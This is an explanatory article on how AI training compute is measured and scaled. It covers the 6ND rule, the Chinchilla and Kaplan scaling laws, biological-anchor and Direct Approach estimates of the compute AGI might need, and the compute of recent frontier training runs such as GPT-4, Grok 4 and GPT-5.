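# The training compute needed for artificial general intelligence, and what could reduce it

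## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, defines it in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes abandoned attempts, pilot runs and the computation the model later does for its users. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip rather than the total computation in a training run.

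People count these operations because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The European Union's AI Act relies on that link when it uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also rely on the link between compute and capability. AGI here means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, though forecasters' definitions vary. If capability rises with compute, it makes sense to ask how much compute AGI would take and whether better methods could reduce that amount.

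### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very long formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Most are in large matrices that multiply the input at each layer. A smaller group, the embedding parameters, first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Chinchilla, which the AI company DeepMind built and described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters. Like most language models, it is a transformer, which means it can use information from earlier pieces of text when it processes each new one, through an operation called attention.

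The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At that rate, the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla amount to roughly a trillion words.

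Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions and measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent, in the geometric mean. The loss cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

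Training lowers the loss in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text (the forward pass) and the training program computes the loss. The program then computes the gradient (the backward pass), which is how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs used batches of about half a million tokens, and their standard run took 250,000 steps.

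### Six operations per parameter per token

In the forward pass each parameter multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because every matrix multiplication in the forward pass calls for two on the way back: one yields the gradient for the parameters themselves, the other hands the gradient on to the layer before. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, total compute is therefore

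C ≈ 6ND.

For Chinchilla, 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 6ND rule, which Kaplan and colleagues introduced, is a good approximation. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, they got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. The rule's main omission is the part of attention that compares each token with the others in view. The ratio of that part's compute to all the rest is about the number of tokens in view divided by twelve times the model's width. For Chinchilla, with a width of 8,192 and 2,048 tokens in view, it adds about 2 per cent; with 100,000 tokens in view, it would roughly double the total. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, uses only the active parameters in the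 formula.

Developers often don't disclose N and D. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe how to estimate compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Epoch AI applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model whose training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, so a wrong guess within that range can put the estimate off by a factor of 1.7.

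The phrase "compute density", sometimes used in discussions of AGI, has no standard meaning. It may refer to the total FLOP in a training run, which was 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. It may refer to FLOP per token, which is 6N in training, or 4.2 × 10^11 for Chinchilla; *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses a per-token count of this kind to measure model scale. Or it may refer to the FLOP/s available in one connected system; a cluster would have to sustain 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s to finish Chinchilla's run in 30 days. These quantities can change independently. A mixture-of-experts design lowers FLOP per token, but the run's total can still rise if the developer uses the saving to train on more tokens, and a slower cluster can perform the same total by running longer. Without qualification, compute density means the total FLOP that one training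 run needs to reach a given capability.

### Scaling laws and the best split

A budget C fixes only the product of N and D. A developer can spend it on a large model that sees little text or on a small one that sees a lot. To find out which is better, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses, a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit, and α and β determine how fast the added losses fall as N and D grow.

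In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants fit them poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, three ways of using Chinchilla's compute budget compare as follows.

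| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

Moving far in either direction reduces one penalty but increases the other by more, so the loss is lowest at a point in between. By calculus, this is where a 1 per cent increase in model size and a 1 per cent increase in data would lower the loss by the same amount. For this budget, the best point is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. As the budget C grows, the best model size N grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), which here is 0.51, and the best amount of data D grows as C^0.49.

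Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a very different split, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Under their rule, a tenfold increase in compute should go to a model more than five times larger, trained on less than twice as much data. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should instead grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every evaluation.

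Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two teams' results differed because of how Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate, the size of each update to the model, over a run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained little. They rebuilt the Kaplan set-up and got an exponent for N of 0.84 on one dataset, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had ignored, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser for each model size lowered it to 0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the disagreement mainly to a related problem,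 which is that Kaplan's team left embedding parameters out of the count while studying small models, in which embeddings are a large share. Simulating the Chinchilla formula under those conditions gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The explanations overlap, and both attribute Kaplan's result to measurement at small scale.

Later refits support equal growth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gets exponents of 0.51 and 0.49 from the Chinchilla data, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which re-extracted the data points from the published chart, gets about 0.50. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit agrees with it, but *Neural Scaling Universality*, using a different form of the scaling law, puts the best ratio at about 36. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds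 systematic biases in the most widely used method of finding the best split, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained on the same budget.

The split between model size and data that is best for training may not be best for a company with many users, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10^13 tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data instead would reduce the total compute for training and use by 28 per cent. Developers have gone much further in practice. Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Chinchilla, was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). By the 6ND rule, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times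 Chinchilla's total.

### Putting improvements on one scale

A better split is one of many ways to reach the same loss with less compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain to compare such improvements. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement, and C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match that model's performance.

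The oversized 280-billion-parameter run in the table can serve as the old method. It uses 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.992. By the same formula, a well-split run needs about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to reach that loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.9. Epoch AI defines effective compute as actual training compute multiplied by this gain. A well-split run that uses the full 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP therefore has an effective compute of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, measured against the oversized baseline. A different baseline would give a different number, so a figure for effective compute means very little unless the baseline is stated.

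In this example the gain is the same at every budget, because the old method always makes its models too large by the same factor. The error in Kaplan's rule, however, grows as budgets rise beyond the range his team tested, so the gain from correcting it also grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, and estimate it at 3.7 for 2023 budgets. Davidson and colleagues caution that an improvement worth five times the compute on one benchmark may do nothing on another, whereas extra training compute tends to help broadly.

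### Loss and capability

AGI is defined by what a system can do, but loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Gopher and Chinchilla show that the two can be only loosely related. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 0.03 nats. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report average accuracy of 60.0 per cent for Gopher and 67.6 per cent for Chinchilla. The two models also differed in optimiser and data mix, so the split of compute between model size and data may not explain the whole gain. Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where accuracy fell from 37 to 32 per cent, though a drop of that size on one subject may be noise. The toxicity of the text the models produced barely differed.

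Part of the reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are ordinary. A model can gain a skill that matters in few places, such as finding the right step in a proof, with hardly any change in the average. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but Epoch AI points out that developers can tune models to do well on them in ways that do not carry over to real use. The scaling law does not identify a value of L at which a system could do nearly all cognitive work, so a forecast of AGI based on FLOP needs a separate source for the link between loss and capability.

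## Estimates of the compute that AGI would need

Forecasters have estimated the compute that AGI would need by relating compute to capability in the human brain and by extending trends in the measured progress of AI systems. The brain is the only system known to do the full range of human cognitive work, so the computation it performs gives a first guess at what a machine would need. The estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

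### The brain and the human lifetime

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can. Carlsmith wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods for estimating this.

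The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so signals cross synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. Simple models of how a signal affects the receiving neuron use 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the compute for learning fits within the same range, and that the brain's other forms of signalling add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. Using one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would raise the total to about 10^21 FLOP/s.

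A second method starts with the compute needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s to match the ten images a second that a person can recognise. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that this task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity and that human-level recognition would take 100 times the classifier's compute. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his figures for two of these inputs "very made-up". The same method applied to neural-network models of the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

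The third method starts from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the same power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is only a loose ceiling, since the brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOP. The fourth method compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside supercomputers. One comparison gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith did not check it.

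Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's task performance, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both estimates assume that someone has the right software. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

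Carlsmith's figure is also for running a system, and training one takes much more compute. His example is an image classifier that used about 10^10 FLOP to process one picture and about 10^19 FLOP to train. The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain's speed is to multiply that speed by the length of a human education. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

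Training Llama 3 70B took about six times the central estimate of lifetime compute, by the 6ND rule, and the model is not AGI. The lifetime total is therefore too low for current methods, though it could be enough for methods not yet invented. It also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn.

### Cotra's six anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built on his brain estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is not identical to AGI, but Cotra expected that a single model with such an effect would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

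Each of her six anchors starts from a biological quantity and adjusts it. Three of them, the neural network anchors, share one calculation. With her central values for the constants, it is

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters. She assumed roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, in line with existing networks, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The term 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, which she estimated from how data needs had grown with model size in machine learning.

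H is the horizon length, the time a model must act before its performance can be compared with another version's. For predicting text, the horizon can be as short as one token, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next token. For handling customer calls, it is a few minutes at most, and for learning a profession, it could be years. Each training example has to last one horizon, so training with a horizon 1,000 times as long takes 1,000 times as much compute.

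Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She assumes a one-hour horizon, 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, which is more than a bee's brain performs and less than a mouse's. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 examples, each an hour long. Training would therefore take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP per second × 6.5 × 10^10 examples).

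For a transformative model, she considered three ranges of horizon:

- Short horizons, with a median of 32 seconds, lead to a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of 20 per cent, meaning her probability that it best describes the true requirement.
- Medium horizons, with a median of about 9 hours, lead to 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The weight is 30 per cent, the highest of the six.
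- Long horizons, with a median of about a year, lead to 10^38 FLOP, with a weight of 15 per cent.

The case for a long horizon starts from the fact that people need far less practice than neural networks to learn a new skill. Cotra suspects that natural selection produced this ability over many generations. Each generation lasted months or years, and it was clear only afterward which animals had learned well. A training process that searches for the same ability may need as long to score each attempt.

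A model can learn long tasks without waiting for their final outcomes. People can rate its individual steps, as a parent praises a child for doing homework years before the child benefits from it. The model can also imitate experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota used a horizon of about two minutes and still beat human players, although a game takes about 20 minutes.

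If training needs a mix of horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. A share of 80 per cent gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20 per cent gives 4.4 years. Nobody has measured this share, and going from 80 to 20 per cent raises the compute requirement by a factor of about 100,000.

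AI systems since 2020 provide some evidence about Cotra's horizon, the delay before a model gets feedback during training. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, points out that models now do tasks that take people hours, and concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds. But a model may be able to do tasks much longer than its training horizon. Language models get feedback on every token in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. Their ability to do hours-long tasks suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks, which favours the short-horizon anchor. The evidence is mixed, because later training often scores a model only at the end of a long attempt.

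The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of about five years, but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. Its median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, and its weight is 10 per cent. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could do this soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, compared with 100 or fewer per step in ordinary networks. She also noted that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost, the video-game learner would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, yet nobody had managed to build one.

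The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a person's brain performs by adulthood. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative, and partly because human-made artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She then ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to those up to 10^27, arguing that some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

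The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by an average population of 10^21 animals and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, about what she assumed for a nematode worm, to get 10^41 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent, and the last 10 per cent of her probability is for requirements greater than any of the six anchors would predict. Added up from the lowest anchor, the weights pass 50 per cent at the medium-horizon anchor, so the median is around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. The date she derived from this distribution, in the 2050s, now looks too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed.

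*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects many alternatives to Cotra's evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP. One critic objected that Cotra had left out the animals' environment, though his own estimate for simulating one, up to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more, would hardly change her total. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Another critic, Ege Erdil, got 10^45 FLOP by converting all the solar energy the Earth received into computation at the physical limit of efficiency. Astral Codex Ten gives that number for Cotra's own anchor, but her report gives 10^41. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, they got 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure.

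Erdil also raised a selection effect. Only a planet where intelligence evolved can have anyone to make the estimate, so Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a typical attempt to evolve intelligence might need up to a million times more compute. Marius Hobbhahn argued that AGI could need less compute than the anchor implies, because evolution is an inefficient way to search. He would cut the anchor's weight to 3 per cent.

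### Extrapolating to text that passes for human

The Direct Approach estimates the compute AGI would need without relying on biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much compute a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's. They assume that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a model that writes scientific papers. If a judge has to read several papers to tell the model from a talented scientist, the model must be able to do research about as well as that scientist.

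The scaling law for loss supplies the numbers. The quantity L − E, the loss above the minimum for a perfect predictor, measures how far the model's text differs from human text. It is also the evidence, in nats, that an ideal judge gains from each token on average. Starting from even odds, a judge needs about 1.76 nats on average to become 90 per cent confident. Human judges miss many clues, so they need more tokens by some slowdown factor s. The number of tokens they have to read is therefore

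k ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E).

Chinchilla's L − E is 0.156 nats by the corrected Chinchilla formula, so an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to identify its text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, which raises the figure to about 600 tokens, or roughly a page. For transformative AI, Epoch AI sets k at about the length of a scientific paper, with an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. To reach it, L − E would have to fall to 0.0044 nats, 1/35 of Chinchilla's.

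Liu observes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the reducible part of the loss doubles the time a judge needs to tell the model from a human. Under the corrected scaling law, each halving takes about 50 times more compute, so reaching 0.0044 nats takes about 3 × 10^32 FLOP. The original Chinchilla exponents, which Epoch AI used, give about 10^35 FLOP. The correction lowers the estimate by more than two orders of magnitude, even though it barely changes predictions for existing models.

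The slowdown factor matters even more. Epoch AI took its values from an internal poll, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. Across that range, with everything else fixed, the compute requirement varies by about eight orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by having people try to distinguish model text from human text, which would narrow the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

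A commenter on the post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the lowest loss that a given architecture and training method can reach. If E is above the true unpredictability of human text, a judge could still identify the model's output even after unlimited training. The gap may be small for a flexible enough architecture, but even a small gap could matter when the target is 0.0044 nats.

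Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because a model can be competent without imitating humans. For example, it can play excellent Go in a style that no human would use. Epoch AI later adjusted for this by taking the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and the estimate and multiplying it by five-sevenths, so an estimate of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. The fraction is a judgement about how loose the bound is, and no measurement supports it.

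### Extrapolating model size and task length

A cruder estimate starts from benchmark scores. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak guessed that a system able to work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. He based this on trends on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and on the need for longer memory and fewer errors. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule gives about 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP. Barak called his figures extremely rough and expected that such a system would need new ideas as well as scale.

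Task length measures useful work more directly than loss does. METR, which tests AI systems, records how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, plots these lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fits a line on which a model with ten times the compute does tasks about five times as long. Extending the line gives about 10^31 FLOP for tasks that take people two and a half months and about 10^35 FLOP for tasks that take 100 years. The post treats the ability to do 100-year tasks as weak superintelligence.

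The line fits the data only moderately well, with an R² of 0.73, and task length correlates more closely with release date than with compute. Newer models benefit from better algorithms as well as more compute, and the plot cannot separate the two effects. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks. In a fit to only four GPT models, ten times the compute made tasks 3.2 times longer instead of five. Making tasks 1,000 times longer takes 4.3 orders of magnitude more compute at the fivefold rate and 5.9 at the 3.2-fold rate.

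Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, has made such fits harder to interpret. Commenters on the post noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained this way, lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less to task length than a FLOP of pre-training, so total training compute no longer determines what task length to expect from a model. One commenter expected trends from the period when pre-training dominated to be of little use for predicting later models, and new trends to emerge only in 2026 or 2027.

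Counting the FLOP has also become harder. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. The same commenter estimated that chips might reach 12 per cent of their peak speed in this stage, against about 40 per cent in pre-training. If a developer divided chip time equally between the two stages, reinforcement learning would account for less than a quarter of the FLOP. An outsider who assumed the usual 30 to 50 per cent utilisation for both stages would overestimate the total. At the time of the post, Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, so the plot left them out.

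Models trained this way also use more computation when they answer, because they write out long chains of reasoning. Astral Codex Ten links this to a faster rise, from around 2024, in the length of tasks that models can complete. A fit against training compute alone therefore overstates how much training compute contributes, since some of the gains come from the extra computation used to answer.

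### The estimates compared

The table gives each estimate as a power of ten, so 31 means 10^31 FLOP. The Direct Approach figures use Epoch AI's median inputs before its downward adjustment.

| Estimate | What the compute would produce | Power of ten | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain speed × lifetime | The computation in one human upbringing | 24 (range 22 to 26) | – |
| Lifetime anchor | Transformative model | 28 | 5% |
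| Barak's model size | Above-average remote worker | 28 to 30 | – |
| Short-horizon anchor | Transformative model | 31 | 20% |
| Task-length fit | Tasks of 2.5 months, half of them completed | 31 | – |
| Direct Approach | Papers that pass for an expert's | 32 to 35 | – |
| Genome anchor | Transformative model | 33.5 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon anchor | Transformative model | 34.5 | 30% |
| Task-length fit | Tasks of 100 years, half of them completed | 35 | – |
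| Long-horizon anchor | Transformative model | 38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Transformative model | 41 | 10% |

Many of the estimates fall between 10^28 and 10^35 FLOP, but this is weak evidence that the answer does too. The estimates have different targets, and most of the methods are uncertain enough to span that whole range. In Cotra's formula, going from a short to a long horizon adds seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute covers only four orders of magnitude but has almost the same effect, because a higher brain figure implies both more compute per second and more parameters, which require more data. Each tenfold increase in the brain figure therefore raises the training total about 60-fold.

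### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the biological approach altogether. He argued that the computation in a brain depends on how evolution solved a problem with living cells. AI researchers use other materials and methods, so they might need far more or far less computation, and the biological number doesn't help predict the ratio. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also expected a paradigm change that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He compared this to aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900, mostly because they knew more. If current methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

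Carlsmith estimates how much compute would probably be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and says the minimum could be lower. He therefore doesn't treat the brain's compute as a requirement. But his estimate does not help much in predicting training compute, because a computer fast enough to run the right software is no use until someone finds that software, and the brain's speed does not determine how long the search will take.

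Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against Cotra's neural network anchors than against her evolution and genome anchors. The neural network anchors take the size of the model from the brain, but they take the relation between size and data from machine learning. Her figures also explicitly assume the algorithms of 2020, and she expected later algorithms to need less compute. For the evolution and genome anchors, hardly any evidence from AI connects the biological quantity to a training run.

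Astral Codex Ten adds that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by 2026, and that scaling laws had mostly held. It also reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's forecast. The stranger anchors therefore matter less, but the forecast still depends on the brain figure and the choice of horizon.

Barnett and Besiroglu object to the anchors for a more practical reason. Models built on them usually predict only when human-level AI will arrive, with no intermediate results that anyone could check. The Direct Approach predicts such results, since researchers can measure how many tokens judges need to identify each new model's text. Yudkowsky's second argument still applies to it, because it extends the scaling law of one architecture by about nine orders of magnitude or more. A better training method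 could make both its estimate and Cotra's far too high.

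## How much compute real training runs use, and what limits concentrating more

The largest training run with a known compute estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one-twentieth of the 10^28 FLOP at the low end of many estimates of the compute needed for AGI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
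| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6 × 10^25 |

The GPT-3 figure follows from the 6ND rule. Outsiders have to estimate GPT-4's compute from the hardware. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. If each chip ran at about a third of its peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The other figures come from Epoch AI, as shown on *Power & grid demand*, a website about data-centre electricity. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark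 scores. Those estimates are not evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because they are based on that assumption.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, it grew a little over fourfold a year. But the models with the most compute aren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute.

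Estimates for 2026 models are scarce. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, and its list of the largest runs has no figure for leading models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but it is unclear whether any developer has done a run that large. After GPT-5's release, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

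### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each full generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, and about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour and reasoning.

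Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

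OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and more training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. A GPT-5 that followed the old pattern would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, and You estimated that this would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI needed those chips for experiments and serving users.

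The saving cannot recur in the same way. Epoch AI cites one estimate of post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would equal it in eight months. After that, any large increase in post-training compute would also greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

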